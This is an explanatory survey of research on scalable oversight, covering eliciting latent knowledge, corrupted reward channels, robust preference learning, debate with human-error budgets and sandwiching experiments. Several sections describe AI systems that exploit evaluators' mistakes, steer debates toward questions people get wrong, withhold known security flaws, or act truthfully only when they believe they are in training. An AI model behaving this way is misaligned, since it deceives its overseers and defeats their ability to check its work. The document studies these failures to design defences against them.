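In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works in every case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions in early 2022. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, but ARC found counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

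One family of proposals rewarded reporters for changing their answers when reality changed but the video didn't, since a human simulator would give the same answer both times. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that chooses at random from the stories that fit the video, so its answers vary a great deal without revealing what happened.

A proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why so many approaches failed. The proof concerns an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that an AI can learn, the AI must reproduce them to earn the most reward. Every fully capable AI then becomes an "evaluation simulator", which is the human simulator extended to any kind of evaluator. For example, if Hugh always overlooks errors near the end of a long contract, training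 will favour an AI that calls contracts with such errors correct.

When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, honest AIs and evaluation simulators earn the same reward, even if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. A training method that looks only at behaviour may therefore produce either. Friedl and colleagues don't rule out that methods that look inside the model could solve this. They also assume that people and the AI use the same variables to describe the world, so a real system would also have to translate between different concepts.

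The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on what happens inside models. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the approaches in the 2021 report as alternatives that ARC no longer pursues. An ARC researcher wrote that the center's conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since they first interned there in 2022. In June 2026, ARC's Michael Winer gave his view of the plan, in which researchers would watch how structure develops in a model during training, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate. They wouldn't have to wait for a failure to appear in tests.

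Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He hopes that explaining why a model gives good answers in training would show when it will stop giving them. For instance, a model might give truthful answers only when it classifies its situation as training.

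Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built models for testing ELK methods. The models were trained to look for security flaws in code and to withhold what they find when the overseer appears not to know the answer. The strongest model resists attempts to extract the answer much better than earlier test models did, and it keeps its ability to find the flaws. Developers can test an ELK method on such a model because they know both that it is withholding something and what the right answer is.

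Models that aren't trained to hide anything may be easier to question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's underlying belief from many of its responses, then compares this estimate with the model's answer to a single question asking for a probability. For the best models, the single answer has over 90% of the full estimate's predictive performance, while weaker models do significantly worse. But the full estimate also comes from the model's own responses, so a model that consistently gave the answers a human would give could score just as well.

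*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes closest to using an idealised overseer directly. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, tells the model how good the oversight is, and then asks it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking its work. The model has to extrapolate, because no ideal evaluator takes part in training. On questions that no human can check, developers would still need a way to tell whether the model had learned what is true or only what a more careful human would believe.

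## Cross-checking feedback when some of its sources are corrupted

To compare possible Hughs, an AI has to predict truthfully what each would think. A less demanding check compares judgements the AI actually receives, from several people or from one person in different conditions. How well this works depends on how many of the judgements are sound, and researchers have calculated how many are enough in some simplified settings.

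### One state, one witness

A reinforcement learning agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in, two rewards between 0 and 1. The true reward R(s) measures how good state s really is. The observed reward R̂(s) is what the agent receives there. A corruption function C connects the two:

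R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

In an uncorrupted state, the corruption function C leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C turns any reward there into 1. The same model covers a supervisor who has been deceived. Unlike random noise, this corruption doesn't average out over repeated visits.

If every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.4 when it bakes cakes. Both numbers may be correct, or the true rewards could be 0 and 0.6, with a corruption that turns every reward r into 1 − r. The robot can't tell these two cases apart. It loses 0.6 per step if it always showers in the second case or always bakes in the first. The safest policy is to divide its time equally, which loses 0.3 per step in either case. Everitt and colleagues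 prove more generally that any agent's worst-case loss (its "regret") is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Limiting the corruption doesn't solve the problem by itself. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes environments with 100 unprotected states, at most two of them corrupt, in which an agent can lose 99% of the reward it could have had. Even an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can lose this much, because it settles on the state that looks best on the evidence, and that state may be corrupt. The agent sees each state's reward only from that state, so it has no other observation to check a false reward against.

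### Why two corrupt observers require five

The remedy is decoupling, which here means that an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. For example, the robot could stand in the kitchen and ask a person whether its showers are useful. A corrupt state may distort everything the agent observes from it, but nothing the agent observes from other states.

Suppose at most q states are corrupt and the agent can travel between all of them. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can learn every true reward if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

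- The agent can observe the state's reward from a place known to be safe.
- The agent can observe the state's reward from more than 2q places.

With q = 2, the second condition requires at least five observers. If the true reward is 0 and both corrupt observers report 1, the other three report 0 and win the vote, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance which observers are corrupt. With only four observers, the vote could tie at two each, and the agent couldn't tell which pair to believe.

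Fewer than five observers are sometimes enough. If three report the same reward and at most two are corrupt, at least one of the three is not corrupt, so the reward must be correct. Five are needed to guarantee an answer whatever the corrupt observers report.

The guarantee provides little information about speed. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has made every observation. With ten states, four actions and an expected journey of at most five steps between any two states, the proof's limit on the expected time is about 21 billion steps, though a sensible agent should be much faster.

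Ordinary reinforcement learning never meets the second condition when there is any corruption, because each state is observed only from itself. An agent that learns by watching a person act does somewhat better, but it mostly learns about states it could soon reach. Stories can describe almost any state from almost anywhere, so learning values from them could give each state plenty of observers. Careful human evaluations can meet the first condition if the agent receives them in a laboratory that its developers have secured against interference.

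### Judging an influence from outside it

For human overseers, the equivalent of a state is the condition in which someone gives a judgement. Suppose an AI assistant flatters Hugh every evening, and its developers want to know whether this is good for him. After a month, Hugh shouldn't be the only judge. The developers could also use an opinion he recorded before the first evening and ask his sister, his doctor and a colleague who has never used the assistant. If at most two of these five judgements are corrupt, the majority is right.

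That conclusion depends on counting influences correctly. If the assistant has also been talking to the sister, the doctor and the colleague, four of the five judgements are suspect. Developers therefore need to know what the judges have in common, which they can't learn from a list of names.

The proof also assumes that all sound observers report exactly the same reward, which people rarely do. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, both corrupt judges give the wrong one, and each sound judge independently errs 10% of the time. A panel of five is then right only if all three sound judges are right, so it fails about 27% of the time. A panel of nine with two corrupt judges fails about 3% of the time.

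Prejudice is harder to fit into the model because it depends on what a person is judging and stays with them wherever they go. The counting condition suits corruption that depends on the observer's location, like the short circuit in the shower. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

They also offer a fallback for agents without enough observers, which works for any cause of corruption. In this method, called quantilisation, the agent picks at random from all the states with a high observed reward instead of going to the highest. This helps because false rewards tend to be at the very top. If good states are common and the agent can stay in any state it likes, it loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward when 0.1% of states are corrupt, and at most about 53% when 10% are. A developer could similarly choose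 at random among an AI's well-rated answers, since the top-rated one may be the most flattering.

Corruption may also be detectable from its pattern. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, show that an algorithm can identify the corrupt states if the corruption is "spiky" enough. Extreme ratings after a single bad night might stand out in this way, but a mild prejudice that affects every rating would not.

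### States an agent must never enter

In the voting scheme, the agent may visit corrupt states to collect their reports, and it can always leave again. But some real corruption is permanent. If an AI brainwashes Hugh, it can no longer get feedback from him as he was before.

Vanessa Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, therefore studies an agent that tries never to enter a corrupt state, where neither the reward nor the human's advice is reliable. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates, which means that a human advisor acts in its place. The agent starts in an uncorrupt state, and the advisor must meet four conditions for as long as it stays in one:

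1. None of the advisor's actions leads to a corrupt state.
2. None of them permanently loses long-term value.
3. The advisor chooses a nearly optimal action with a probability of more than ε, which can be small.
4. At least one nearly optimal action is certain to keep the agent out of corrupt states.

The advisor can therefore be quite unskilled, as long as they never choose a disastrous action. An earlier version of the model required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice.

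The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before acting, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If no suitable action passes, it delegates to the advisor and learns from the advisor's action. It drops hypotheses that become very improbable. To keep the agent away from corrupt states, Kosoy treats each one as a dead end with no reward.

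Under these assumptions, the agent's regret shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4), up to a constant. The discount factor γ is closer to 1 the more the agent values the distant future, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps it plans for. Halving the bound takes a planning horizon sixteen times as long. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a bound for an agent that gets only one attempt in an environment with traps. The proof covers finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the developers have to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon.

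Kosoy calls the conditions on the advisor unrealistic for humans. They also require the advisor to be able to avoid every catastrophe already, which excludes an important use of advanced AI, preventing catastrophes that people can't prevent alone. A later version relaxes this requirement by letting the advisor lose some long-term value while a catastrophe threatens.

An advisor can also fail to recognise a catastrophe. Suppose the AI proposes a complicated gadget that is really a self-replicating robot, and Hugh sees nothing wrong with it. The guarantee protects him if he would never build a machine he doesn't understand, because the AI is then not allowed to build one either. If he sometimes builds such machines because a colleague recommends them, the guarantee doesn't apply, since he doesn't meet its conditions.

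In this scheme, Hugh's actions provide the information about the real overseer, and the idealised overseer is Hugh in an uncorrupt state. The agent assumes that Hugh started in that state and tries to keep him in it, but doesn't test whether he is in it now.

### How much corruption can preference training tolerate?

Developers often train AI on preference labels instead of numerical rewards. Four papers from 2026 prove what a learner can still achieve when some of the labels are wrong. Two of them start from a finished dataset. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues) uses data that describes the preferences of several agents, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai) studies a common method that trains a model directly on preference labels. The other two concern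 learners that collect labels as they go. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai) aims for good results in the worst outcomes, and *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues) combines labels from several sources.

| Work | Corruption allowed | Effect on the error bound | Needed in advance |
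|---|---|---|---|
| Nika and colleagues | A fraction ε of the data, below one half | Adds a term close to ε if the data are varied enough, or √ε if they are less varied | The value of ε |
| Yang and colleagues | K flipped labels | Adds terms that grow with K, including bias from the defence itself | An upper limit on K |
| Ni and Lai | C flipped labels | Adds a term proportional to C | An upper limit on C |
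| Shi and colleagues | A total deviation of ω per source | Adds a term proportional to ω | An upper limit on ω |

If 1% of the data is corrupt, ε is 0.01 but √ε is 0.1, which is ten times larger. To get the better rate, ε, Nika and colleagues need sound data that cover every relevant kind of behaviour. Collecting more data of the same quality reduces the error from small samples but not the error from corruption. The proofs also assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to find the weights.

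Yang and colleagues remove the K pairs whose labels could do the most damage if flipped, whether or not anyone has flipped them. In the simplified models they analyse, flipping a label changes its contribution to training by a fixed amount, which developers can calculate beforehand from the two answers. Suppose that out of 10,000 pairs, 100 could each do ten times as much damage as any other pair, and an attacker can flip 100 labels. Removing those 100 pairs cuts the attacker's greatest possible effect by about 90%. But the removed pairs may also be the most informative, and losing their sound information can cancel the gain. In the worst case, the simplified bound for the combined error is slightly higher than the attacker's greatest effect with no defence.

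An attacker does more harm when the learner concentrates on bad outcomes. The corruption term in Ni and Lai's bound is proportional to C/α, where α is the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, that the learner tries to improve. When the learner focuses on the worst 5%, the term is 20 times as large as when it maximises its average result. Their algorithm limits the harm by giving less weight to comparisons on subjects where it has little data, because one false label could change its estimate most there. It sets each weight before it receives the label.

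The model that Shi and colleagues use comes closest to the distinction between real and idealised overseers. It contains an ideal judge, who prefers one result to another with some probability, and M real sources, whose probabilities may differ from the ideal. The budget ω limits how far each source's differences may add up over T rounds. Up to constants and logarithms, and if the learner already knows how its actions affect the world, the regret is at most

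√(T/M) + ω

With T = 10,000 rounds and one source, the first term is 100. With 100 sources it falls to 10, because their random errors average out. Adding sources doesn't shrink the second term. If each source's probability is 5 percentage points off in every round, ω is 500, and adding 99 sources makes little difference.

A constant prejudice is therefore the worst case for this method. Its contribution to ω grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round never approaches zero. Occasional lapses that become rarer over time would do much less harm. Regret also depends on how the learner combines labels. A learner that pools them and ignores the deviations can have a regret of about ω√T. With ω = 10 and T = 10,000, that is 1,000, whereas the formula for 100 sources gives about 20.

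All four guarantees require developers to know roughly how much corruption to expect. In tests on real datasets, researchers often flip the labels themselves, so they know how many are corrupted, but developers who collect ratings from strangers have to guess. Guessing too high makes the learner overcautious or discards good data, and guessing too low can void the guarantee.

### An error that every human shares

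Suppose all people are more easily convinced by a confident answer than by a hesitant one, and all five members of the panel approve a confident answer that is wrong. The developers have set q = 2, so three matching votes are enough to count as proof, and the rule certifies the error. The assumption that q = 2 is false, because all five judges are wrong and q is therefore 5. That calls for at least 11 judges, but the six new ones would make the same mistake.

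Shi and colleagues use a similar case to prove that the ω term is unavoidable. One of two options is slightly better, but every source is equally likely to prefer either, regardless of which is better. The labels therefore give no information about which option is better, and adding more sources doesn't help. If the ideal judge would prefer the better option in 55% of comparisons and the other in 50%, a learner that has to guess has an average total loss of 250 over 10,000 rounds.

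In the delegation scheme, a shared error may be present from the start. If Hugh's judgement is already corrupt when the agent first meets him, the agent has no sound state to protect. The agent may also copy a harmful habit of Hugh's that everybody considers normal, because it's something Hugh might do.

Methods that measure corruption by the fraction of corrupt labels can sometimes tolerate an error that every source shares. Suppose every human misjudges the same 1% of comparisons. Every source is then corrupt, but ε is only 0.01. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learner can estimate the weights from the correctly judged comparisons and may correct the others, which a vote on each comparison couldn't do.

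This correction works only if the error is an exception. If people give confidence too much weight in every comparison, the labels will consistently support that weight and the learner will adopt it. Everitt and colleagues point out more generally that, without further assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

Developers would then need an observer that doesn't share the error, and a reason to trust it other than its agreement with people. A clock at the destination would be enough for Hugh's question about the length of a flight, but no instrument can settle the choice between two transit systems, because somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable.

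## A debate protocol that tolerates some wrong human answers

Voting can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, but the mistake does little harm if no conclusion depends on it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei devised debate, a method in which one AI argues for a claim, a second AI looks for flaws, and people answer only the small questions that the argument finally comes down to. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, added a rule that a claim wins only if it would still stand with a limited number of human answers wrong, no matter which ones.

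### From a large tree to one human answer

Debate uses a question tree, as amplification does, but follows a single path through it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a social-science paper and claims that the published literature justifies one of its statistical assumptions. Suppose that 99 papers bear on the matter, and that the claim is true if most of them are correct and support it. A debate could run as follows:

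1. The first AI, the proponent, splits the claim into 99 smaller ones, one for each paper, and states which of them are true.
2. The second AI, the challenger, picks one where it thinks the proponent is wrong.
3. The proponent splits that claim further, and the challenger picks again.
4. Once the remaining question is simple enough, Hugh answers it. The proponent wins if his answer matches its own, and otherwise the challenger wins.

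If every claim splits into 99 parts and the tree is three levels deep, it has about 970,000 leaves. Hugh answers one of them.

This works only if the challenger can find the false parts. A dishonest proponent may write an argument whose flaw is too hard for an equally capable rival to locate, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a protocol that avoids this problem if the question can be split so that small errors in the parts don't change the overall answer.

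Theorists treat Hugh as an oracle, meaning that a procedure can put questions to him but can't examine how he reaches his answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, the number of human answers needed can stay fixed however long the AI's computation is. The paper also allows the oracle's answers to vary randomly, with a fresh draw each time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result can therefore correct random slips, but not errors shared across the repetitions.

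### Letting the challenger overrule people

Irving writes the human oracle as a function:

H : X → ΔY

X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. If Hugh would say "yes" to a question 80% of the time, H gives "yes" a probability of 80%.

Let N be a slow procedure that works through the whole tree and asks H at every leaf. Debate is a cheaper way to get N's result, so even a perfect debate gives a bad result if N does. Irving considers a case where N would be safe with error-free people but isn't safe with real ones. The real overseer is whoever answers at the leaves, and the idealised overseer is someone who answers the same questions without error. A single assumption limits the gap between them:

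Pr[H is wrong on x] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from µ

Here µ is a distribution over questions, and ε = 1% means that people are wrong on at most 1% of questions drawn from µ. Nobody has to know which questions these are, or whether the errors come from tiredness, lying or prejudice. If developers do know where people go wrong, they can hopefully deal with those errors in other ways.

The new rule gives the challenger a budget of the same size:

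1. The challenger chooses a classifier R, which marks each possible question with a 1 or a 0.
2. The questions marked 1 may make up at most a fraction ε of µ.
3. If the debate needs a human answer to a marked question, the challenger can replace that answer with any other.

The challenger could mark the set of questions that people actually get wrong, so a claim that survives every permitted set also survives that one. If the claim is false, the challenger can mark those questions and put in the right answers. Irving concludes that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, the proponent can win if and only if some argument for the claim is robust to errors on an ε fraction of questions.

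Suppose µ consists of 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so the challenger can overrule ten answers. Whether a claim survives depends on how much spare support it has:

| What the claim rests on | Answers the challenger must overrule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is needed | 1 | Fails |
| 66 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is needed | 17 | Survives |
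| 20 conditions must all hold, with one question for each | 1 | Fails |
| 20 conditions must all hold, each supported by all 21 of its own questions, and a majority decides each | 11 | Survives |

The last two rows could describe the same plan. A proponent can make a fragile argument sturdier by finding several separate grounds for each step, if they exist.

### A frozen copy of the challenger

The challenger can't write its classifier down because there are too many questions to mark. Even 20-word questions drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary would number 10⁸⁰. If the challenger instead marked questions during the debate, it could overrule any inconvenient answer, and nobody could tell whether it would have stayed within its budget on the rest of µ.

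Irving solves this by saving a copy of the challenger once it has seen the main question, and using that copy as the classifier. To find out whether a question is marked, the system queries the copy, then resets it to the saved state so that earlier queries can't influence later ones. The proponent and the challenger both continue from the point where the system saved the copy, so they can anticipate what it will mark.

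Before the debate begins, the system draws questions from µ and counts how many the copy marks. This takes little effort because nobody has to answer the questions. Out of 10,000 draws, a copy that marks 1% of µ would mark about 100, give or take 20, while a copy that marks 2% would mark about 200.

The unsolved problem is that the frozen copy's whole strategy, including which answers are worth overruling, must be worked out before the proponent makes any arguments. Irving would like to build the copy gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how. There is no simple way to divide the budget among the branches, because people may be asked the same question in different branches.

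With realistic limits on computing power, a challenger can mark only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently. If people's mistakes follow no pattern that the challenger can compute, it can't mark them all, and a false claim that depends on them may get through. Irving suspected that some useful guarantee would remain, but he wasn't confident.

### A million everyday questions

The guarantee depends heavily on where the questions in µ come from. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters end up asking.

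Suppose people are wrong on 10,000 of a million everyday questions, which ε = 1% allows. Those 10,000 would make up about 1% of a random sample, but debaters don't pick questions at random. A proponent that wins more often when people are wrong in its favour will learn to steer its arguments towards such questions. If 90% of the questions at the leaves come from those 10,000, people answer 90% of the leaf questions wrongly, even though the assumption about everyday questions is true. A low failure rate in Christiano's 100-million-question test could mislead developers in the same way.

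The overruling rule helps if the challenger knows which 10,000 questions are affected, because it can mark them all. But the challenger can also use the same budget against true claims. If a hard scientific question always leads to unusual questions, these may together make up at most 1% of everyday questions, so the challenger can overrule every answer the proponent relies on. Questions that never come up in everyday life use none of the budget, since they have probability zero under µ.

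Developers could instead measure errors on the induced distribution, which is the distribution of questions the trained debaters ask. They can always record these questions, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. The limit on human error then applies to the answers that decide debates. But it is much harder to believe that people stay within the limit, because training selects questions that help debaters win, and people may be wrong on far more than 1% of them. Changing the rules, including ε, may also change how the debaters play and therefore which questions they ask. Irving notes that the limit remains an assumption with either distribution.

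Developers could still look for warning signs in records of the induced distribution. If debates about many different subjects began to end in the same narrow, peculiar group of questions, developers would have reason to check people's answers to those questions first.

### How large should ε be?

Irving wanted an assumption about people that experiments could verify. Wei Dai asked how any experiment could verify it, since for many of the questions that matter, nobody has correct answers to compare with. Irving gave two partial solutions.

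One is to put more effort into some of the questions, for example by giving them to a team with more expertise and time. Suppose such a team goes through 1,000 questions drawn from µ and disagrees with Hugh on ten. If the team is right, his error rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. The comparison can expose errors caused by haste, tiredness or ignorance, which a rested team of experts is less likely to make, but not a prejudice that the experts share. The method also requires developers to know µ, which Irving admits is hard.

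His other suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended work, then lower it slightly. Irving said this option "isn't amazing", but expected developers to set many safety parameters this way. It finds the largest error rate that the method can tolerate while remaining useful. People's actual error rate may be higher, and the procedure would not reveal this.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too crude, because a person's error rate changes with their condition, their skills and the difficulty of the task, and manipulation can produce errors in a chosen direction. Irving's guarantee still holds if the error rate varies, as long as it never exceeds ε. But an ε measured on rested people in a quiet office may be too low for the same people at the end of a shift or after a long exchange with a persuasive AI.

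### Does any hard claim survive?

Wei Dai also objected that a challenger with a budget of ε might be able to defeat almost any difficult claim. His analogy replaced the people with an imaginary oracle that can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Suppose the debate is about one program that the proponent can't analyse without the oracle. The oracle answers needed for this debate cover only a tiny fraction of all programs, so the challenger can overrule all of them within its budget. Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply addressed only the choice of ε.

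The 99 papers show that the worry also applies outside computer programs. When µ contained 1,000 questions, the claim with 66 supporting papers survived. If µ contains a million questions, the challenger can overrule 10,000 answers, which is more than enough to cover all 99 papers. The claim then fails, even though the evidence is the same, because µ includes many more questions unrelated to the claim.

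Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, avoid this problem by counting errors only among the human answers a computation uses, so the number of other questions in the world doesn't matter. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of those answers are changed. With ε = 10%, at most nine of the 99 answers could change, and the claim with 66 supporting papers would stand.

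Under this condition, a single AI can prove its result without a rival. It commits to a full list of questions and answers, and a verifier compares a random sample of them with people's real answers. If more than 10% of the listed answers differ from people's real ones, just 29 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a difference.

Chen and colleagues assume that people's answers are correct, but the same margin allows for some human error. If people are wrong on 4% of the questions, the AI's false entries can safely cover only another 6%. Finding that smaller share with the same confidence takes 49 checks instead of 29. If people are wrong on more than 10%, no number of checks can guarantee the result. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods help mainly when errors are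 independent.

Li and colleagues build the requirement into the debate. At each split, the challenger may show that the proponent's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, in which case the proponent loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks one part at random, using probabilities it can calculate from the structure of the argument without knowing which part is false.

In the example with 99 papers, if a proponent claims that two-thirds are in its favour when the majority is really against it, it must have lied about at least a sixth of the 99. Checking one of the papers it claimed at random then finds a lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. If the proponent claims only 50 papers, one lie may be enough to fake a majority, and a random check finds it only 1 time in 50.

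The sensitivity of an argument, ρ, is roughly 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Over d levels, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 runs give a 99% chance of catching it. Those runs need about 300 human answers, compared with 970,000 for the full tree. With ρ = 50, the chance of catching the false claim in one run could be as low as 1 in 125,000. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to asking people questions and reading their answers can do substantially better on such a tree.

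This gives a partial answer to Wei Dai. Hard claims can survive if their support is broad at every level, and arguments in which every step must hold are the least likely to survive. But the protocol treats human answers at the leaves as correct, so an honest proponent can lose if people wrongly reject a true answer, and a challenger who chooses the right path can lose if they wrongly accept a false one.

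### When a person carries out a check wrongly

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption for questions with a definite answer. In their model, an AI defends a claim and a person checks details of it. Two numbers describe each check: q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does everything right, and c is the lowest chance that the person does everything right. If every wrongly executed check might let a false claim through, the chance of a pass is at most

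q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person keeps a score that starts at 1, divides it by q̄ after each passed check, and rejects the claim if any check fails. If the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the AI adapts its answers.

This can take a very large number of checks when the human makes mistakes. Suppose an AI has drawn up a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If a single requirement is broken, q is 0.99. With c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.991, and reducing the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5% takes 332 passed checks. A good schedule must also pass all 332, and if each mistake by the organiser led to a rejection, its chance of doing so would be practically zero (0.9³³²).

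Checks that each cover more of the claim do much better. To test a multiplication of two large tables of numbers, a person can use a quick randomised check that catches a wrong result at least half the time. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five such checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong result to 3.3%, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort limits it to 6.2%. Redoing it does worse because the person has more opportunities to make a mistake in the longer task. However, the five checks are slightly more likely to reject a correct result. The human reliability figures are assumptions, and nobody has yet tested the method on people.

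Developers would also struggle to measure c. It must hold for every check, after any conversation and against any AI, whereas the limit ε applies to an average over many questions and so allows people to be wrong every time on a few. An AI could give accurate information but arrange it so that the person is more likely to misread it. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that an average success rate, across people or tasks, doesn't justify a value for c.

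Their simulations with AI models in both roles show that an average can obscure large differences between sets of questions. On a set of difficult science questions, a small model accepted 15% of a stronger model's false initial answers unchanged and 67% of its true ones. On a harder set, with the same two models, the small model accepted 32% of the false answers and 25% of the true ones.

### Errors that survive review

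Training can push an AI towards the checks that people get wrong, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make this argument about AI agents that do safety research. Training on human approval rewards work that looks correct to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

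Suppose an agent's early work contains 1,000 kinds of mistake, reviewers notice 950 of them, and training removes exactly those 950. The agent is now far more accurate, but the reviewers' success rate on its remaining mistakes has fallen from 95% to zero. Developers who still relied on the old figure would take a lack of complaints as evidence that the work was sound. The same could happen in debate, because training selects the questions at the leaves by their effect on who wins.

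Bowkis and colleagues expect this to matter most for tasks with no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small test model reveals about a more powerful one. Debate and amplification can split such a task, but some pieces will require the same kind of judgement, and experts may disagree about them. Splitting still helps if people judge the pieces better than the whole, but it is not yet known whether they do in safety research.

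Correct answers at every leaf may still combine into a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten research papers each report that an AI passed a test for hidden goals. Before the tests, the AI was as likely to have hidden goals as not, and an AI with hidden goals would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, the ten passes reduce the probability of hidden goals from 50% to about 0.1%. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and that any AI would pass all ten tests, the ten passes reduce the probability only to about 9%.

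An evaluator who overlooks the shared theory would be about 90 times too optimistic, even after reading every paper correctly. Irving's limit doesn't cover this mistake, because ε counts wrong answers at the leaves and every leaf answer here is correct. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

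## Experiments that measure how human judges go wrong

Irving's debate rule needs a limit, ε, on how often people answer wrongly, and developers need evidence about real people to choose it sensibly. The most direct way to get that evidence is to ask people questions whose answers somebody already knows. Each wrong answer is then a measured difference between the real overseer and a better-informed judge, who stands in for the idealised one.

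The usual design is called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which an AI does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants use the AI to do the task as well as they can, without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. The AI knows more than the participants do, and they have no sure way to tell when it is wrong. Everyone may be in this position with a more capable AI.

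### Two tasks from 2022

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version in 2022, using existing answer keys instead of experts. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers subjects from high school to professional level. The other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, although the story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

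Five people worked on each of the two tasks and could chat freely with a language model. The design requires participants who lack the knowledge or skill the task needs, so Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant on each task. These two people scored 84% and 89% without help.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
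| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The story task measures missing context unusually well. A reader with five minutes and a reader with plenty of time can be the same person, so the gap of about 45 points between them approximates the gap between a real overseer and an idealised one. The model's help closed about 63% of the 45-point gap, and about 55% of the gap on the exam questions.

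Help from the model also made people more confident. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When the four participants' combined vote reached the scale's maximum confidence (99%), it was right 81% of the time.

Unlike real overseers, participants also learned the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which of their strategies worked.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

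Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examination had helped, for example when participants reset the conversation and asked the same thing in a different way. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found that participants sent more messages on exam questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). Participants did best when they sent none. A repeat of the study with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

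Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and the model's when they didn't. A rough calculation shows how well this could work. If people either knew the answer or guessed among the four options, their score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. Suppose it did equally well on the questions people couldn't answer, and they took its answer to all of them. Without catching any of its mistakes, they would then score about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues measured.

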